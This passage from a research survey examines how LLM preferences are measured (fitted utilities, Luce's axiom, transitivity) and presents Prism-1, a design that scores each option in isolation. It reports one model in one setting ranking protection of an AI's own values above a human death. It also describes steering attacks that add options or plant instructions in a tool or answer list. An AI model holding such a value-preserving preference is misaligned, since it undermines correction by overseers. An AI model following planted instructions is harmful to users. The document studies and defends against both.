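The ratios between utilities varied much more. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in each of the five settings and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. The figure was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

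This measure exaggerates the instability somewhat. The largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest, even if the setting makes no difference, and a ratio becomes erratic when the outcome in the denominator is close to "no change". Two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. But Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates contain an exponential, which can magnify such a difference. If the gap between two countries grew by a factor of 1.55 while the slope *a* stayed the same, a rate of ten to one would become 35 to one.

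Close comparisons can also reverse between settings. With the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions with the video script and for none in the other three settings. A researcher who used only the school essay would have reported an alarming preference that the bare question doesn't show.

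These results show that utilities can rank options almost perfectly and still be a poor basis for statements about how many lives in one place equal one life in another. They don't test Luce's axiom, because the setting changed and no option was added.

### Several orderings in one model

A model may also have no single set of utilities. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, American city populations, and isotope half-lives. They first tested for strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate over C must be at least the larger of the other two win rates. Even when the wording and order of the prompt were fixed, every model violated this condition in every area by more than sampling error could explain.

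They rightly conclude that no single utility per item can explain the data under any independent and identically distributed noise. But they also write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which is true only under their narrow definition of a random utility model.

If every option's noise has the same distribution, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the utility gap between them and rises with it. With unequal noise, a larger gap can come with a lower probability. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, but A beats C only 63% of the time, because C's utility varies so much.

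*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the classical form of Thurstone's model, in which the standard deviations are equal, from the form in which they can differ. Mazeika and colleagues allowed unequal standard deviations, so violations of strong stochastic transitivity don't refute their model.

Thurstone's model with one mean per item can't produce cyclic majority preferences, because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the standard deviations, and means can always be ranked. Correlated normal noise doesn't change this. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which had to say whom a car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Unless this cycle is a sampling accident, it rules out every version of the model with one mean per item.

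Their alternative is a mixture of orderings. On each occasion, the model in effect draws one of several sets of utilities and answers from it, with some chance of a coin toss instead:

P(i over j) = sum over k of π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(u(j,k) − u(i,k))) ]

Here π(k) is the probability of drawing set k, α(k) is the chance of a coin toss, and u(i,k) is the utility of item i in set k. The mixture can produce cycles, just as a vote among people with consistent but different rankings can.

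DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations follow several orderings. Denver is the third-largest city on the list in two of them, which together account for 41% of the answers, but it is 41st in the main ordering. A single utility would hide this difference by putting Denver somewhere in between.

To check that the mixture wasn't merely fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model did. Its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and populations.

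The mixture does not explain every violation of strong stochastic transitivity. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and area, the violations occurred even though the mixture needed only one ordering. Unequal noise or near-copies are more plausible explanations in those cases. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a mixture from correlated noise.

Larger menus could help distinguish them, because a mixture makes definite predictions for menus of three, as in the example of car lovers and bus lovers. Chawla and colleagues held out only pairs, so these predictions are still untested on their data.

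### What high accuracy supports

Fitted utilities have more support than these problems suggest. Forced choice is standard in behavioural economics, and averaging over both orders of the options markedly improved Mazeika and colleagues' predictions of held-out pairs. Their utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also correlated highly across seven languages, and when prompts used different labels, contained typing errors or included long stretches of unrelated programming work.

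Later studies support the ranking in other ways. Wang and colleagues had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, such as answering one of two questions. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) predicts utilities for tasks from the internal activity of two open models, so the utilities reflect something that the models compute. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a known attitude to risk, and their fit accurately recovered that attitude from the model's choices on portfolio menus not seen in training.

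High accuracy on held-out pairs is evidence for a ranking, though, and only weak evidence for the size of the gaps between utilities. The usual measure, which Autenrieth also used, checks only which option is ahead. In the example with ten inferior Paris trips, the fit is off by 23 percentage points on Paris versus Rome but still picks the right winner in every pair that isn't tied. Easy pairs also raise accuracy, since almost any method would predict that a model prefers a horse to an asteroid impact.

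The robustness checks have a similar limit, because they mostly changed the form of the question rather than its context. In Trhlik and colleagues' study of country preferences, rewording the question significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 10% of tests, changing the sampling temperature did so in 5%, and changing the task around the question did so in 37%. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also warns that the preferences may belong to the character the model is playing.

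Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's utilities affect anything besides its choices. They fitted utilities to seven models and predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three language models judged each pair of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

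| Difference between the two prompts | Which entry | Share of wins | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without an appeal to try hard | With the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

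The models wrote better when told to, and the judges could tell the difference. Their entries were worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful outcome, so the models did not simply ignore the outcome. But the ranking of outcomes had no detectable effect on quality, and the interval allows for only a small one.

This counts against reading a fitted utility as a goal that the model pursues, though the utility can still be an accurate summary of the model's choices. Developers may have wanted an assistant that does equally good work whatever the reward. Mazeika and colleagues' test of free-form answers suggests a modest link between utilities and behaviour. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

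### A test before using the numbers

A researcher can find out how far a set of fitted utilities extends by collecting a modest number of larger menus. The following protocol combines the checks that the various studies used separately:

1. Choose about a dozen outcomes. They form 66 pairs and 220 menus of three, few enough to offer all of them.
2. Present each pair in both orders and each menu of three in all six. Estimate position bias as a separate term, as Wang and colleagues did, and report how often the model gives the same letter in every order.
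3. Add a paraphrase of some outcomes. First offer the paraphrase and the original separately against the same rival, to check that they are equally attractive.
4. Add decoys that are worse than only one of two rivals, then swap which rival is better than the decoy. Include an option that is worse than both. Choose rivals that are nearly tied, since a one-sided menu can hide an effect.
5. Ask some of the questions again with only the wording changed. This shows how much the answers vary when the options stay the same.
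6. Fit the utilities to the pairs and predict the menus of three. Then fit several models to the pairs and half of the larger menus, and predict the other half. The candidates should include the plain logit, Thurstone's model with equal and unequal noise, a nested logit and a mixture.
7. Repeat the whole procedure in at least two of the settings in which people will use the model.

The comparison in step 6 should score the predicted percentages, not just the predicted winners. It should also test every candidate on the same held-out choices, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does. In that study, estimating a model's preferences together with its decision errors predicted new choices better than estimating the preferences alone.

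A researcher who can read token probabilities needs 1,452 queries per setting to cover the 66 pairs and 220 menus of three. If the researcher has to sample answers instead, 330 per menu are enough to detect a shift of about 0.35 nats on a balanced menu. That makes 94,380 calls, slightly fewer than Autenrieth made for pairs alone.

If the utilities from pairs predict choices from the larger menus about as closely as the reworded questions in step 5 do, the researcher has good grounds for using the differences between utilities. If they predict only the most popular option, they support only a ranking. In that case, the researcher can measure an exchange rate directly by raising the number of lives on one side until the model chooses each option equally often. This still gives a separate answer for each setting, but it doesn't depend on the assumed shape of the noise or on the other options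 in the pool.

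## Whether machine choices should obey the axiom, and how to make them

When an added option changes a model's odds between the original options, the model may be making a mistake or responding sensibly to the new menu. Economists have debated the same question about people since the 1950s. The question is now also practical, because engineers have built a language model that can't violate Luce's axiom.

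### Good reasons to switch

Luce and Howard Raiffa gave an early example in 1957, two years before Luce's book on the axiom. A waiter offers steak or fish, and the customer orders fish. The waiter then remembers that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak, because in the customer's experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and only good restaurants cook steak well.

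Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) retell the story in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* and see nothing irrational in it. But if many customers reason this way, steak's share of orders rises when the menu grows, which violates both regularity and constant odds. Someone who saw only the orders might conclude that the snails had worked as a decoy.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) added two examples. A guest takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. With two apples on the tray, the guest takes an apple. In the other example, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues tell it, a woman accepts a new acquaintance's invitation to coffee, but goes home if he also offers marijuana. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's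 aims, values or norms.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the menu plays a different role in these examples. The customer cares about the quality of the steak and uses the menu only as evidence of it, so a reliable restaurant guide would have done as well. But the guest's rule about the last apple can't be stated without mentioning what else is on the tray.

Defenders of consistency conditions often reply that the examples describe the options in too little detail. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* cites Arrow's requirement that a description include "everything that matters to the agent". Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are then different options, and the guest's choices are consistent. But if every change of menu may count as a change in the options, no choice can violate the axiom. Someone has to decide which changes matter, and this requires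 knowing what the chooser cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues work out such a redescription in detail and accept that Sen's point still holds.

Another defence limits the conditions to menus that carry no new information, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* questions whether anyone can draw that line independently. *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, an online discussion, has an example with three bets:

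- A pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2.
- B pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1.
- C pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173.

When only A and B are available, A looks better because B seems to have at most a one in four chance of winning. Adding C reveals a likely factorisation in which the smallest factor is 71, so B becomes the best bet. One reply in the discussion proposes testing people only after they have seen all the options, as Simonson and Tversky did in their microwave oven study.

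A researcher could do the same with a language model by describing every option in both prompts and changing only which ones are available. This would also keep the text nearly constant. But an unavailable option can also act as a decoy, so the extra option could have influenced the choices even if the odds stayed the same.

Lists of labels also carry information. Suppose a bank adds "card not accepted" to a list that includes "card not working". The new label suggests that the old one covers only faulty cards, so a model should now give "card not working" less probability when a shop has refused a customer's card. A change in Jev's odds after an irrelevant label is added therefore proves an error only if each label keeps the same meaning on every list.

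With near-copies, such as the red and blue buses, constant odds are themselves the strange result.

### The case for constant odds

In 1977 Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality", and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer their theorem as formal support for this view. They also note, however, that the weights that decide between equally good options may reflect past experiences or mental associations unrelated to the options' merits. The axiom requires only consistency, so a model that always favours brands with short names could satisfy it.

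The practical case for obeying the axiom is stronger. Jev belongs to a group called System One models, which give their probabilities in a single pass without writing any text. Developers use them for tasks such as choosing a tool for an AI agent or the next button to press on a web page. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prism-1* that other software usually assembles the list of options, and that an attacker may be able to add to it. If the model obeys Luce's axiom, an added tool may be chosen itself, but it can't switch the choice from one existing tool to another.

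Constant odds also let a developer store a score for each tool and reuse the scores on any future list. If the odds depend on the list, each score is valid only for the list that produced it, and replaying yesterday's decision with one more tool installed may change the answer in a way nobody intended.

These arguments are strongest when each option can be judged on its own and a right answer exists. They are weaker for the guest with the fruit tray, whose reason for choosing a pear depends on what else is on the tray.

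### Why each score must ignore the other options

Teng and colleagues ask what a system must look like if it is to satisfy two conditions for every text and question. One is order invariance, which means that listing the same options in a different order changes no probability. The other is Luce's axiom. Their proof takes four steps:

1. By order invariance, the probabilities depend only on which options are in the menu.
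2. By Luce's theorem, each option then has a fixed weight for a given text and question.
3. Choose one reference option and set its weight to 1. The weight of any other option is its odds against the reference in a menu of two, so no third option can affect it.
4. Let the score s be the logarithm of the weight. The probabilities then follow the logit formula, with a score s(o) that depends on the text, the question and option o alone.

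The converse holds because the logit formula does not depend on order and keeps the odds between any two options constant. Any other formula violates at least one of the conditions in some case.

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation at each token draws on other tokens through attention. An ordinary prompt lists the options under letters, and the model's answer draws on the whole list. Such a model could satisfy both conditions only if its score for each option happened not to depend on the other options. To guarantee the conditions, a designer has to prevent any token that contributes to one option's score from drawing on another option.

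Prism-1 does this by giving each option its own block of text. All blocks follow a shared context, which contains the text, the question and a request to judge whether the following candidate is the correct answer. Tokens in a block can draw on this context and on earlier tokens in the same block, but on nothing in the other blocks. Every block also starts at the same numbered position, as if its option came directly after the context, so the model has no trace of a list order. At the last token of each block, the system reads

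s(o) = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

and turns the scores into probabilities with the logit formula. This has a natural interpretation. Suppose the model separately gives three candidates an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of being correct. The odds of "yes" are 4, 1 and 0.25. If exactly one candidate is correct and the three judgements are otherwise independent, the probabilities are 4/5.25, 1/5.25 and 0.25/5.25, or 76%, 19% and 5%.

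The model processes the shared context once and all the blocks in one pass. If a developer adds a tool, the system needs to score only the new block.

### How training makes the scores comparable

A block contains no instruction for an ordinary language model to answer yes or no at its last token, and without training Prism-1 got only about 30% of validation questions right. Teng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 9,100 questions with known answers. For each question, training minimises −ln P(correct option), where P is calculated from the scores of all the options. This raises the correct option's score and lowers the others, especially that of the strongest wrong option. The other options therefore affect how the model learns to score, but they can't affect an option's score after training. The options don't need to be shuffled because the model can't detect their order. Training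 took between 50 and 85 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip.

This probably explains why Prism-1 avoids most of the accuracy loss in Jev, which was 8.7 percentage points less accurate when it judged each label with a separate yes/no question. Teng and colleagues also tried a longer version of the blocks that works without training. It was 6.0 points less accurate than an ordinary prompt on Gemma 4 12B and 2.9 points less accurate on Qwen3-8B. After training on the same data, the standard version of Prism-1 was 0.9 points behind on Gemma and level on Qwen.

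### Results on five sets of questions

The test questions had 2 to 20 options and included bank messages, newsgroup posts and choices of web page elements. Each cell of the table lists the figure for Gemma 4 12B first, then the one for Qwen3-8B. All the methods except set-based prompting used the same training questions.

| Method | Correct | Correct in two different orders | Answers changed by one shuffle | Questions that an added option could steer |
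| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 80.4% / 77.9% | 77.8% / 74.3% | 7.1% / 7.4% | 11.7% / 11.6% |
| Average over rotated lists | 81.0% / 77.9% | 80.5% / 76.6% | 2.3% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Options sorted by text | 81.1% / 78.7% | 78.1% / 74.4% | 0 / 0 | 7.6% / 6.2% |
| Set-LLM | 75.5% / 72.1% | 75.5% / 72.1% | 0 / 0 | 11.2% / 15.7% |
| Set-based prompting | 48.1% / 50.9% | 48.1% / 50.9% | 0 / 0 | 34.1% / 28.6% |
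| Prism-1 | 79.5% / 78.0% | 79.5% / 78.0% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

For sorted options, the two orders are A–Z and Z–A. Set-LLM and set-based prompting are earlier designs that hide the order of the options but still let the final answer depend on all of them.

Prism-1's zeros follow from its design, although rounding errors can tip a near-tie. The experiment was needed to test whether the design would reduce accuracy, and the differences from the ordinary prompt are not statistically significant. When an answer counts only if it is right in both orders, Prism-1 is ahead by 1.7 points on Gemma and 3.7 on Qwen.

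The steering rates assume an attacker who can make many attempts. The researchers drew ten irrelevant options for each question and, for the ordinary prompt, tried each at the start, middle and end of the list. They counted a question as steered if any attempt switched the answer from one original option to another. A single irrelevant option in a random place switched the answer for only about 3% of questions. The highest steering rates, 34% and 29%, were for set-based prompting, which answered only about half the questions correctly before any irrelevant option was added.

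An added option could also steer commercial systems, Jev on 10.9% of questions and its competitor Mercury Decide on 16.0%. Repeating the same question as many times, with no added option, changed 5.1% of Jev's answers and 1.5% of Mercury Decide's, so about half of Jev's figure could be random variation.

An attacker can also write instructions into an option, such as a claim that a particular wrong answer is the only valid choice. With the most effective wording and position, this made Gemma switch to the named answer on 23% of questions and Qwen on 10% under the ordinary prompt. It never worked on Prism-1, because the planted text cannot affect any other option's score. Instructions hidden in the customer's message or web page could still affect every score.

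Teng and colleagues then tried to regain whatever the model had lost by not comparing options. They added a channel through which each block could draw on the others, but the trained model barely used it. A separate layer that compared the finished options raised accuracy by 0.9 and 0.7 points, but irrelevant options didn't change its answers, so the gain probably came from extra capacity rather than comparison. Comparing options inside the model seems to add little, at least on these questions.

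### Where isolation fails

Prism-1 evaluates each option without access to the others, but some questions can't be answered that way. For example, "none of the above" is correct only if the other answers are wrong, and identifying the odd one out requires comparing all the options.

It would also work badly for the restaurant customer, because the score for steak can't take the frog's legs into account unless a developer adds a sentence about the kitchen to the shared context. Adding that sentence fixes the choice, but the odds between two dishes are then constant only across menus with the same context. Developers would have to decide which facts about a menu belong in the context, much as Sen's critics have to decide which facts belong in the description of an apple.

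Duplicating an option lowers the probability of the others, as Luce's axiom requires. For example, adding a copy of the only wrong label could cut the right label's probability from 66% to 49%. The right label would still be the most likely, so the drop matters only to systems that act on the probability itself, such as one that sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

Prism-1 also did worse than the ordinary prompt on JevBench, a set of 139 questions unlike those it had trained on. It scored 3.6 points lower on Gemma and 4.1 points lower on Qwen. With so few questions, the gap was significant in only one of six training runs. But a skill the model learns in an hour of fine-tuning may well transfer less reliably than answering with a letter, which it has been trained on far more.

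The effect of longer lists is another open question. Kev-4B, which also scores options separately, lost accuracy faster than Jev as the list grew to 255 labels. Teng and colleagues tested lists of no more than 20.

All these tests have right answers, but a similar system could also score outcomes such as a pet parrot or a bicycle. Its design would guarantee that each outcome had the same utility on every menu. This would not show that the original language model had such utilities, because the training and the isolated blocks would have imposed them.

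### Cheaper remedies

Several remedies need no fine-tuning. The table compares their approximate cost for a list of 20 options.

| Remedy | Can reordering change the answer? | Can an added option change the odds between others? | Cost with 20 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over rotations | Yes, but less often | Yes | 20 full lists |
| Sort the options | No | Yes | 1 full list |
| Shortlist, then compare | No | Yes | 20 yes/no questions and usually a few short lists |
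| Reorder repeatedly and average | No | Yes | 20 yes/no questions and up to 400 full lists |
| Count pairwise wins | No | Not within a fixed pool | 380 questions about pairs |

Rotating a list puts each option in every position equally often but leaves out most orders. The rotations of A, B, C are B, C, A and C, A, B, and none of these three orders puts C directly before B. Reversing the original list therefore gives a different set of rotations, which may produce a different answer. With 20 options there are about 10^17 such sets. Averaging over one set still makes an answer more stable, and in the Prism-1 experiment this method had the lowest steering rate of any that violates the axiom.

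Sorting the options alphabetically takes almost no effort, but it hides the model's sensitivity to order more than it fixes it. Sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7% of the answers on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. Adding an option to a sorted list also moves every option after it down one place, so it can still steer the choice.

Huang and colleagues propose a method called Runoff. The model first judges each option alone with a yes/no question. The most likely options form a shortlist of at least three that holds at least 99% of the probability. The model then compares only these, in every rotation of their ranking, so the original order doesn't affect the result. With 20 options, Runoff was three to four times faster than averaging over rotations and about as accurate, though on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions, it was 1.5 points behind with Qwen3-8B and 3.1 points behind with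 Gemma. An added option that reaches the shortlist can still change the odds between the others.

Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, starts from the same kind of yes/no ranking, averages over its rotations, re-ranks the options by the result, and repeats this up to 20 times. The final answer is the average over all rounds. Compared with a single round of averaging in the order given, this improved calibration in nearly every test and left accuracy about the same, but it took up to 20 times as much computation. The extra computation is hard to justify unless the exact probabilities matter.

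None of these methods handles near-copies. Teng and colleagues suggest merging duplicates before the model sees them, which would restore the 66% in the example above. Merging is easy when two tools are identical but harder when they are only similar. Jev didn't treat even a paraphrase as a perfect duplicate, and merging "card not working" with "card not accepted" would erase a distinction the bank wants.

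A developer can also impose consistency after the model has answered. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow did this in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) for a car assistant that reminds drivers what to pack, such as an umbrella for a walk in the rain. They asked a model about every pair from a set of 40 objects, in both orders. Each object got one point for every object it beat and half a point for every tie. Given any set of these objects, the assistant then picks the one with the most points. If it breaks ties at random with equal chances, it satisfies the version of Luce's axiom that allows some probabilities to be zero.

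The points also matched the strict preferences of an imagined user more often than the model's raw pairwise answers did. With GPT-4, the points reproduced 85% of those preferences and the raw answers 80%. With the weaker Llama 2, the figures were 68% and 21%. The method needs 1,560 questions for each situation, such as a trip to the park in the rain, and the researchers tested it only on models from 2023.

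Choices from any part of the pool of 40 objects stay consistent, but adding objects to the pool can bring back the dependence on other options that the method was supposed to remove. Suppose A beats B, and the developer adds two objects that both beat A and lose to B. Such cycles occur in models' answers. Among these four objects, B now has two wins and A has one, so the assistant picks B over A even when neither new object is on offer.
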